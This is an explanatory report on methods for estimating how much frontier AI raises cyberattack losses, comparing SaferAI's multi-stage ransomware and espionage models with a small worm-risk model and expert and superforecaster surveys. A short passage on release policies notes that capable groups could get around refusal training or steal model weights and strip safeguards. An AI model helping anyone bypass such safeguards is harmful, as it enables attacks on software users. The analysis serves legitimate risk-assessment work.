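That amounts to 128 successful attacks. Each stage has at least a 50% chance of success, but about 94% of attempts fail at some stage.

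The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack. Murray and colleagues left out three tactics because attackers can manage without them or another stage already covers them. They set the probability of success at 100% for two preparatory tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. A group that fails to prepare never launches the attack, so the model represents that failure as fewer attempts.

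They also had to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. They considered mapping the attacker's possible routes through one typical company network, but rejected the idea because no single network is representative, data at that level are scarce and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues explain that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where AI helps. But a list of specific steps will miss some of the ways an attack could succeed, and an expert judging the whole stage might have allowed for those. Experts may also picture a different attack for each small step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. For state attackers, whose methods are varied and often unknown, the models therefore use only whole tactics.

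To check the review of baseline values, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the small-firm model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and gave the altered model to a cybersecurity expert. The expert questioned all three. For example, they had raised Execution from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. This was easier than an ordinary review because they had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. The result is some evidence that a reviewer would notice a large error, but it doesn't show that the original 50% was right.

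### Why the probabilities are conditional

Each percentage in the table is a conditional probability. The 50% for Execution applies only to attackers who have already achieved Initial Access, and the 70% for Privilege Escalation only to those who have also achieved Execution. In symbols, if *s*₁ to *s*ₙ stand for success at each of *n* stages, then

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

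where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose that half of all firms have such poor security that an attacker always succeeds at two stages, and that the other half have such good security that the attacker always fails at both. Across all firms, the chance of getting through both stages is 50%, because an attacker who gets through the first must be at a poorly defended firm and will certainly get through the second. Multiplying the overall success rates for the two stages, which are 50% each, would wrongly give 25%. The correct calculation uses the conditional probability for the second stage, which is 100% given success at the first, and so gives 50% × 100% = 50%.

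Murray and colleagues simplify the experts' task by asking them to assume success only at the previous stage. This loses no information because every stage in the model is necessary, so an attacker who has succeeded at the fourth stage must have succeeded at the first three. Each probability also depends on the AI model's benchmark level, *B*, so the experts estimate *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*).

The calculation still treats each stage as either a success or a failure. In a real attack, a group might encrypt only half of a firm's machines, or get in but leave traces that help the defenders later. Some tactics also occur several times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single number that covers them all.

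### AND, OR and CHOICE

When the modellers divide a stage into techniques, they have to specify how the techniques combine. An AND node requires the attacker to succeed at all of them. An OR node requires success at only one, and the attacker can try them all. A CHOICE node also requires only one success, but the attacker can try only one technique, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

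Suppose a stage has two independent techniques, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance. With AND, both must succeed, so the stage's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. With OR, the attacker fails only if both techniques fail, so the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. With CHOICE, the attacker tries only one technique, so the chance is 60% if they pick the better one and 55% if they pick at random.

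The type of node also determines how much AI help matters. The table shows what happens if AI raises the weaker technique's chance of success from 50% to 90%, assuming that an attacker at a CHOICE node always picks the better technique.

| Node | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 30% | 54% | 1.8 |
| OR | 80% | 96% | 1.2 |
| CHOICE | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |

The same improvement in one technique nearly doubles the chance of success in one case and raises it by a fifth in another. A modeller who chose the wrong type of node could therefore misjudge the uplift even with perfect estimates for each technique.

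### From a benchmark score to a capability level

Because experts can't estimate a risk factor for every possible benchmark score, Murray and colleagues ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five, from easy to hard, to represent five levels of capability. For each level, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve the chosen task but no harder ones, where "reliably" means more than nine times in ten.

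AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best result Murray and colleagues knew of came from an agent that solved five of 47 tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a level, they added the five ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, they could include before the sum of the ranks passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

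This conversion is crude, and Murray and colleagues call it imperfect. The agent failed at 12 of those 14 tasks but succeeded at three much harder ones. An AI model that can do a few difficult things might be more useful to an expert criminal than one that can do many easy things, but a single level doesn't capture the difference.

Some factors also have little to do with either benchmark. Neither one tests persuasion, for example, yet the small-firm model uses Cybench to estimate whether victims will pay and how much. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is poor, but reasoned that performance on the benchmark's cryptography tasks gives some indication of how good the attackers' encryption is, which might affect a negotiation.

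### Nine experts, two rounds

To estimate uplift in the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This was a convenience sample, and the nine who agreed may differ from those who declined. The researchers followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a form of expert elicitation based on the Delphi method. Each expert first made estimates alone and gave reasons for them. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, then led an online group discussion. Afterwards, each expert made final estimates alone and did not have to agree with the others.

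For every factor at every capability level, the experts answered four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

An expert might put a stage's chance of success between 55% and 85%, with a best guess of 70%, and be 80% confident in that range. Asking experts how confident they are in their range, rather than asking for a range they are 90% sure of, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

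In each round, every expert gave 50 sets of answers, or 200 numbers, covering ten factors at five levels. Murray and colleagues reduced the total by not asking about stages with a baseline of 85% or more, which have little room to rise. Even so, they report that one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

The experts disagreed on points that a single number would have hidden. On the number of actors, some argued that the main barrier to joining an established ransomware operation is reputation or money, which AI doesn't supply. Others expected new groups to form without such connections, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. On the number of attempts, the experts recognised that AI could take over the slowest technical work, but questioned whether a gang would want the attention that more attacks would bring. They also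 disagreed about ransom negotiations, because an AI model that excels at programming may be no better than its predecessors at persuading people.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors, than for probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues say this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the small-firm model, AI could raise the chance of Initial Access from 60% to at most 100%, a multiplier of 1.67. Even if it made all nine stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise by a factor of less than 16. The number of gangs has no such ceiling, so one expert's very high guess can greatly raise the average.

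Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they treated their colleagues' views as evidence. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. For some experts, then, a narrow range was a poor sign that the others would agree with them, and agreement would not have proved them right.

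### From answers to a range of losses

The next task is to turn each expert's four answers into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which can take many shapes but always stay between 0 and 1. For quantities, they use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with its peak at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is

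**mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6**

The expert supplies *m* directly. A computer then searches for the *a* and *b* that make the curve match the expert's stated confidence. *a* and *b* are usually further apart than the expert's lowest and highest values, because an expert who is 80% confident in a range leaves a 20% chance that the truth lies outside it.

Suppose the number of criminal groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. It is higher than the best guess of 10 because the number could be 30 above that guess but only 9 below it. Multiplying best guesses, as in the $102 million baseline, ignores this difference and can give a total well below the average implied by the experts' beliefs.

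The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, choosing an expert at random each time. Taking all the factors from one expert keeps that expert's estimates together, which matters because they may be related. For example, someone who expects AI to bring in many new criminals may also expect it to make each of them more successful.

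It can make a large difference whether each run of the simulation uses one expert's estimates for every factor or picks an expert separately for each factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. If each run uses a single expert, harm either rises 16-fold or stays the same, for an average multiplier of 8.5. If the expert is picked separately for each factor, the average multiplier is 1.5 per factor and only about 5.1 overall. Many runs would also produce totals that neither expert believes in, such as a fourfold rise.

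The final range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses might vary from year to year. The methods paper gives "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of the claims the method could support, but with this simulation such a claim would be about expected damage. Murray and colleagues say their approach probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

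### Higher losses in seven of nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They present the results as an illustration of what such models can show, and think the results may help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first.

They ran each risk model at two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best AI as of October 2025, and is now more than a year out of date. The higher level, which they call saturation, represented AI that could reliably solve the tasks on both benchmarks. At the lower level, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. At saturation, estimated losses were higher still.

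The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, where estimated losses fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect this is partly due to how they made the estimates. In eight of the nine scenarios, an AI model simulating several cybersecurity specialists estimated the uplift, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The count of seven out of nine therefore mostly reflects an AI model's estimates.

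For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues ran the model with both human and AI estimates. Under the AI estimates, the most likely annual loss was about $103 million with the AI of 2025 and $196 million at saturation. The simulation gave a 90% chance that the expected loss was between $9 million and $1.7 billion at the 2025 level, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion at saturation. The human experts estimated much larger increases than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

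The average of the human estimates was also higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high outcomes must have pulled it up. Reporting only the average would make the typical estimate look much worse than it was, but reporting only the middle of the range would hide the very high outcomes that worried some of the experts most.

All nine risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model and that defenders don't improve their security in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. The simulation also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. This probably pushes the estimates down, because a crime that becomes easier should attract more criminals.

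### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues measure two of their three kinds of uplift as ratios:

**efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI / baseline probability of success**

**volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor with AI) / (baseline actors × attempts per actor)**

A firm facing more attacks of the same quality has more alerts to handle, but better attacks may get past its existing defences.

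At the 2025 level of AI, efficacy rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume rose most for phishing by amateurs and for data theft by individuals or very small groups. In the models, AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. That is a reason to be careful with company frameworks that concentrate on novices, though not a strong one, because the evidence comes mainly from AI-generated estimates.

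Target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better defended victims, has no simple formula. Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing pairs of scenarios, one with a small target and one with a large one. If AI were helping attackers to attack larger targets, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks should grow noticeably for the large targets. For ransomware, they found little sign of this, because most of the growth was in attacks on small firms. For state-backed sabotage of infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large facilities than for small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew more slowly.

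The method works especially poorly for attacks that don't happen today. If no amateurs currently attack a certain kind of facility, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new number of actors from scratch.

### Dividing the increase among the factors

When AI changes all four factors at once, it is not obvious how much of the extra harm comes from each. In the opening section's invented example, annual harm rises from $50 million to $138.6 million. The 20% increase in the number of actors adds $10 million if it comes first, but $23.1 million if it comes after the other three factors have grown.

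Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the logarithm of its multiplier, whatever the order. Dividing that amount by the total gives the factor's share.

| Risk factor | Multiplier | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase |
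|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.2 | 0.1823 | 18% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.5 | 0.4055 | 40% |
| Probability of success | 1.4 | 0.3365 | 33% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.0953 | 9% |
| **Total** | **2.772** | **1.0196** | **100%** |

A factor that falls when attackers use AI has a multiplier below 1 and a negative logarithm. Murray and colleagues ignore the minus signs when adding up the total, so the sizes of the shares still sum to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers but halved their chance of success, the shares would be +50% and −50%, and total harm would not change. The shares give only the relative sizes of the changes in the factors.

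No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant or even negative in another. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, and the AI estimators' explanations included the risk of being caught and the limits of the attackers' infrastructure. Murray and colleagues applied the same method to the stages within an attack. Execution, Impact and Initial Access were among the stages where AI helped most, but the results again varied widely between scenarios.

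A developer choosing between safeguards should run the model again with each one in place, rather than rank them by the Shapley shares of the effects they target, because those shares don't measure how much harm a safeguard would prevent. In the invented example, extra attempts account for 40% of the increase on the logarithmic scale. If a safeguard prevented AI from increasing the number of attempts but left the other three effects in place, annual harm would fall from $138.6 million to $92.4 million. That would remove about 52% of the marginal risk, because each prevented attempt would also have had the higher chance of success and the higher damage.

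## Using a few parameters and direct forecasts

To model ransomware against small firms, SaferAI asked each expert for 200 numbers in each round of estimates. Halstead and Righetti used a risk model with only three parameters in their 2026 GovAI report on computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread from one machine to another by themselves. They compared the model's results with direct forecasts.

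### Why a smaller model might do better

Breaking a risk into parts often helps, because people can judge some of the parts better than the whole. Halstead and Righetti agree but argue that modellers can break a risk into too many parts. They cite research in economics and forecasting in which simple models generally matched or beat complex ones, especially when data were sparse. Data on worms are very sparse. The best dataset they found lists only two major worm attacks after 2008, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017.

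Errors in the same direction also compound more when a model has more parameters. An expert who overestimates AI's usefulness at one stage of an attack will probably overestimate it at the next. If the expert sets each of nine stages 10% too high, the product is about 2.4 times the correct value. With three parameters, it is only about a third too high. This comparison somewhat understates the small model's likely error, since one broad estimate can easily be wrong by more than 10%.

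A small model is also easier to inspect, because readers can change one assumption and see how it affects the result. In a large model, modellers make many choices that few readers will check, such as which benchmark to use for each risk factor.

### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes by the highest OC level they can reach, and count each state as a single attacker. They consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. The model's parameters are:

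- Capability, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year.
- Willingness, the probability that at least one attacker in the class would launch one within a year if able to.
- Damage, the economic cost of the attack.

They chose worms partly because a single obstacle, writing an "elite exploit", seems to stop most attackers. An elite exploit is their term for code that can take control of a computer remotely, without its user doing anything, and that works on more than 10 million systems.

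To estimate what AI would add, they asked people to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone (OC2) to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. By default, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards.

This conditional question separates how dangerous a capability would be from whether any AI model has it. A developer can test whether a model has the capability and use the forecasts to judge how much a positive result would matter. Respondents also estimated when AI would reach this level, typically around 2030, which now looks too late.

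The model's most important simplification is that it treats all attackers in a class as equally capable. A capability of 10% therefore means a 10% chance that the whole class can launch a worm, not that one attacker in ten can. Suppose a class contains 10,000 hackers, of whom one in 1,000 would release a worm if able. If one hacker in ten is able, regardless of willingness, there is a 63% chance that at least one is both able and willing. If there is instead a 10% chance that all of them are able, the chance of a release is only 10%.

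The hypothetical study, in which AI helps a quarter of OC2 hackers, fits this assumption badly. Halstead and Righetti also recognise that willingness depends on the number of attackers in a class. In retrospect, they think a separate parameter for that number might have been better.

### The chance of at least one attack

For each class *i*, the chance of an attack in a given year is

***p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ**

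The chance that at least one class attacks is then

**1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)**

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the classes together. Each term, 1 − *p*ᵢ, is the chance that a class does not attack, so their product is the chance that none does.

Suppose there are only two classes, with invented chances of 10% and 20%. The chance that neither attacks is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the chance of at least one attack is 28%. Adding the two figures would give 30%, which is too high because it double-counts the 2% chance that both attack.

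Multiplying this probability by the damage gives the expected damage from the first attack. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion a year. If AI raised the first class's chance from 10% to 40%, the combined chance would rise to 52% and the expected damage to $5.2 billion a year, so the marginal risk would be $2.4 billion a year.

A small model can still leave out connections between its parameters. The formula assumes that the classes act independently, but a war or a new AI model could make several of them more likely to attack at once. Like SaferAI's simulation, the formula also omits any extra attackers an easier attack might tempt.

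Halstead and Righetti count only the first major attack because it would change the odds of later ones in ways they found too hard to model. Companies might improve their security in response, or other attackers might copy the attack. Halstead and Righetti also point out that developers' safety policies mainly address sudden catastrophes, so it is useful to know how much damage could occur before society has time to react.

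With this choice, the model cannot represent a wave of attacks. If one major worm a year were already nearly certain, an increase to ten a year would barely change the result.

### A survey in two waves

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters and gave them a 16-page summary of the evidence that left out the authors' own estimates.

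The first wave ran in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two experts completed only a shorter version. They estimated capability and willingness over three months, forecast the risk directly and compared policies for releasing AI models. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts. It covered only capability and willingness, over a full year. The risk model uses the second wave, so its expert results come from four people.

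The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Unlike SaferAI's experts, they had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. Most of the questions about AI were conditional on something that might never happen, so nobody could later score the answers for accuracy.

The table gives the median estimates, assuming no further AI progress. "Willing" is the willingness parameter, and "able" is the chance of being able to develop elite exploits within a year, which is only part of the capability parameter.

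| Highest level | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Able: authors | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OC2 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| OC3 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| OC4 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| OC5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

At least one hobbyist or lone professional would very likely be willing to release a worm, but people in these groups almost certainly can't develop the exploit it needs. The most capable states can develop it but have more to lose. AI could sharply increase the risk by enabling people who are already willing to release a worm to develop the exploit.

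Estimates differ most on how willing criminal groups and states are. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of OC3 groups at 4%, while the median superforecaster put it at 90%. Halstead and Righetti chose a low number partly because a worm that spreads out of control attracts the police, and because they knew of no criminal group that had released one expecting destruction on a national or global scale. For OC4, much depends on how to interpret North Korea's release of WannaCry. It may show that the country would launch more worms if it could. But North Korea has since made far more money from targeted thefts, which may have made worms less attractive.

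Because the model is small, the effect of these disagreements is easy to see. For the most capable states, all three groups put the probability of being able to create a worm at over 90%. Multiplying the median estimates for ability and willingness gives an annual chance of attack of about 3% for the authors, 5% for the superforecasters and 32% for the experts. Almost all of the difference comes from the estimates of willingness. The experts' figure looks high, since the dataset contains only one major worm attack by such a state in 26 years, NotPetya.

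The medians also don't show how much experts within each group disagreed. Some experts gave OC4 attackers a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, while others put the chance above 50%.

### Three measures of the added risk

The survey and the model produced three main results, which measure different things.

| Measure | Source | Without further AI progress | With the hypothetical AI capability |
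|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual damage from the first major worm attack | Risk model, using second-wave answers | Varies by group | Roughly $1–10 billion higher |
| Chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Direct forecasts, first wave | Experts about 12%; superforecasters about 5% | Experts 41%; superforecasters 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026 | Direct forecasts, first wave | Experts $15 billion; superforecasters $10 billion | Experts $67 billion; superforecasters $33 billion |

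The $1–10 billion increase covers estimates by Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters. Each group's 90% range spans a factor of ten to a hundred. The groups' medians were usually within a factor of ten of one another, but this agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because Halstead and Righetti did not ask respondents about damage and applied their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion to everyone's answers. They also moved some of their less certain capability estimates closer to the survey's. The groups also disagreed about which attackers would cause most of the damage.

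The estimated chance of a $10 billion attack rose about 3.5 times for the median expert and 3 times for the median superforecaster. This result relies on the judgement of a small number of people about an event that, by Halstead and Righetti's estimates, may have happened only once, but it doesn't require the model's formula or an estimate of average damage.

The direct estimates of total damage are the least convincing, because they depend heavily on small probabilities that few people can reliably tell apart. The researchers asked for the probability that losses would fall within each of several ranges, multiplied each probability by the damage, and added the results. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of losses between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If losses in these ranges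 were typically $300 million and $3 trillion, the first range would add about $0.1 billion to the expected total and the second $3 billion. Changing the 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the total by $2.7 billion.

Halstead and Righetti consider the totals without further AI progress implausible because those totals are about ten times what past attacks would suggest. Smaller worms could add to the total, but they expect the largest attacks to account for most of the damage. They therefore give more weight to their other methods. The proportional increases, 4.5 times for the experts and 3.3 times for the superforecasters, may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, because the ratio between the two totals would still be right if respondents overestimated both by the same factor.

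### Safeguards and early access for defenders

First-wave respondents also compared three policies for releasing an AI model with the hypothetical capability:

- Open release without safeguards, the survey's default.
- Restricted access, in which the developer keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals.
- Early access for defenders, in which four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers can use the model without restrictions for four months. Everyone else has restricted access during that time, after which the developer releases the model openly.

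The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative would reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack compared with open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

They generally thought that restricted access would do most to stop hobbyists and lone professionals, while more sophisticated attackers would find ways around it. Many worried that a capable group could steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others. Developers can watch for suspicious use, but may struggle to tell an attacker from a security researcher. Refusals also prevent defenders from using the model to find flaws in their own software.

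Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who may have many flaws to fix. Halstead and Righetti's discussion of software updates partly supports this concern. They think it plausible that 90% of users of common software install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. If it takes three months, companies would have only one month to find the flaws and write the fixes. Halstead and Righetti also expect defenders to start benefiting from new software that developers have checked with AI before release only after 6 to 12 months.

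Some respondents also argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. In 2026, Anthropic did something similar to the first part of this policy when it initially limited access to Claude Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. The survey does not show how a longer period of early access, or one without a later open release, would compare with the other policies.

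### Direct forecasts or detailed stages

The formula for marginal risk assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, so it was not enough on its own to compare these policies. When respondents forecast the risk directly, they could take into account defenders' gains, criminals rushing into a newly profitable kind of attack, and governments intervening as losses grew. A forecast that roughly includes these effects may be more accurate than a precise calculation that omits them.

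Direct questions are also quicker to answer, so researchers can put them to more people. If the answers consistently differ from a risk model's results, the model may be missing something important. It is hard to find out what, because a forecaster who gives only a total does not show how each part of the problem contributed to it.

In an online discussion of their models, SaferAI's researchers argued that asking for a total demands more of experts' mental models than asking detailed questions, because each expert has to work through the whole path from AI capability to damage. Two experts may also imagine quite different attacks while answering the same question. Experts in SaferAI's workshops said narrow questions were easier to reason about, and the researchers found it easier to reach agreement on them.

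Easier agreement doesn't make the final estimate more accurate. If experts agree about every stage of an attack but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together or about something the model omits. The modellers have then settled the disagreement themselves by choosing the model's structure. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that errors in combining the answers might outweigh the benefit of asking narrower questions. They would like to collect direct forecasts as well and use them to find unrealistic parts of their models, but have lacked the time and money.

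A model that leaves out the stages of an attack is also less useful for choosing defences. SaferAI's nine stages can show where AI helps most and where a defender might stop an attack. Halstead and Righetti divide capability into only two parts, developing the elite exploit and doing everything else needed to make a worm.

An AI model that helped only with exploits might add much less risk than one that helped with the whole task. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. State hackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya within about two months, but no lone hacker launched a comparable attack, which suggests that the rest of the work was still difficult. The median expert gave OC2 hackers about a 0% chance of completing that work within a year, and the median superforecaster gave them 7%. However, Halstead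 and Righetti think that a model good enough to develop elite exploits would probably help with the rest, because both require programming skill.

Their model also estimates the risk at only one level of AI assistance. If a developer's test showed that AI enabled 10% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits instead of 25%, the developer could not tell from the published results how much lower the risk was. SaferAI's approach estimates the risk for a range of benchmark scores.

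A risk model with few parameters works best when one obstacle accounts for most of the difficulty of an attack. For worms, that obstacle seems to be the need for elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti note that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities. A single test result would be a poor guide to how much AI helps with those attacks, so an analyst would need to examine more of the stages, even with little data for each.

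## How scenarios are chosen and how coverage is judged

Halstead and Righetti modelled one type of cyberattack, and SaferAI's researchers modelled nine. The number of possible attacks is far larger, because different attackers can use different methods against different victims. A few scenarios therefore have to represent the rest, and which ones analysts choose can matter more than any estimate within them. If analysts leave out the type of attack that AI helps most, better estimates for the others won't reveal the mistake.

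### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues considered describing each attack by five features: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They dropped intent because they could infer it from the attacker and the type of attack, and they dropped defences because those depend on the target.

For attackers, they used the five OC levels. For targets, they took official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors and sorted the sectors into four groups:

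- Financially attractive and data-rich targets, such as banks, hospitals and technology companies.
- Targets of interest to foreign states, such as government, defence manufacturers and communications.
- Infrastructure that relies on industrial control systems, such as energy and water.
- Logistics and mobility, which covers transport and emergency services.

They started with Google DeepMind's list of attack types but found that some entries covered only part of an attack. Phishing, for example, may only be how an attacker gains access. With help from cybersecurity experts, they defined fuller attack sequences, such as ransomware and industrial sabotage.

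In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They reduced these with four filters:

- **Historical prevalence.** They favoured attacks that have been common in the past.
- **Realism.** They removed implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift.** They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.
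- **Removal of duplicates.** They dropped scenarios that closely resembled others.

| No. | Attacker | Target | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Phishing and email fraud |
| 2 | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords |
| 3 | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals |
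| 4 | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic) |
| 5 | OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware with data theft |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware with data theft |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| 9 | OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

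Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, as do scenarios 7 and 8. The researchers used these pairs to look for target uplift, but as a result four of the nine scenarios cover only two kinds of attack. Six of the nine concern financially attractive or data-rich targets, and none concerns transport or emergency services.

The nine scenarios make up less than 2% of the 560 combinations, but this percentage is a poor measure of coverage because one common combination may cause more damage than hundreds of rare ones. Nobody has estimated what share of all cyber losses the nine scenarios represent.

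### Learning from past attacks

Records of real attacks help analysts avoid fanciful scenarios. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind selected attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The company analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, a think tank's database of major incidents, and detailed breach reports from the security firm Mandiant.

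The result was seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, and two common kinds of attack on websites. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the representative basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Statisticians change the goods in that basket as people's habits change, and Google DeepMind plans to update its set of attacks in the same way. The set is mainly meant to show where AI could cut attackers' costs, so it doesn't need to account for all losses.

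A price index also gives more weight to products that people spend more on. Rodriguez and colleagues weight attack techniques by how often attackers use them, which may differ greatly from how much damage the techniques cause.

Their data also have gaps. One major source covers the use of Gemini, Google's AI model, by known hacking groups of the kind that states often support. It would miss groups that Google had not identified and anyone running a downloadable model on their own computers. It also records attempts to use AI, so it doesn't show how often AI made an attack succeed.

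Some of the seven attack types overlap. Rodriguez and colleagues list one ransomware attack as an example of phishing and another as an example of malware. They list Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, under unknown flaws, although their malware category includes worms. The overlap matters little when the list is used to design tests, but an analyst who used the same categories to add up losses could count some attacks twice.

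Relying on past attacks creates a more basic problem, because AI may make new kinds of attack possible. Experts suggested to SaferAI's researchers that AI agents might use AI-driven worms to attack new targets, such as self-driving cars. Incident databases can't show how common such attacks will be. The methods paper recommends including some novel elements in scenarios, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured familiar attacks. They considered this defensible for the following 12 months because novel attacks would probably make up a small part of the risk in that period.

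That period is ending. The justification also fits poorly with their aim of estimating the risk from future AI models, since new attacks may look less like past ones as models improve.

### Rare attacks with severe damage

Selecting scenarios by historical prevalence can also exclude attacks that are rare but very costly. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is a data-damaging worm, and worms would score poorly on recent prevalence. Yet Halstead and Righetti think two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. SaferAI's four filters do not include severity. Google DeepMind's criteria do, and its malware category cites both attacks.

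Halstead and Righetti chose worms largely because of the damage they could do. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, with modest changes, either attack could have caused around $100 billion in damage. They also expected many people to be willing to launch worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, until better security made this much harder.

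The other reason for choosing worms is that they have a single bottleneck, elite exploits. This makes worms convenient to study, but it also means their risk may be easier to estimate than that of most other attacks.

Halstead and Righetti also excluded espionage, physical damage, and worms that do harm only by clogging networks or by taking over computers to send spam. They left out worms that change their own code after release, so their model, like SaferAI's, does not cover the adaptive AI worms that some experts fear.

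A single severe scenario can be enough to show that a release is too dangerous. If the expected harm from worms alone exceeds the limit set by a developer or regulator, adding other scenarios won't lower the total. A low estimate for worms would be much less informative, because the same AI model might still greatly increase fraud or espionage. Halstead and Righetti do not present their work as a comprehensive review, and they call for studies of other scenarios.

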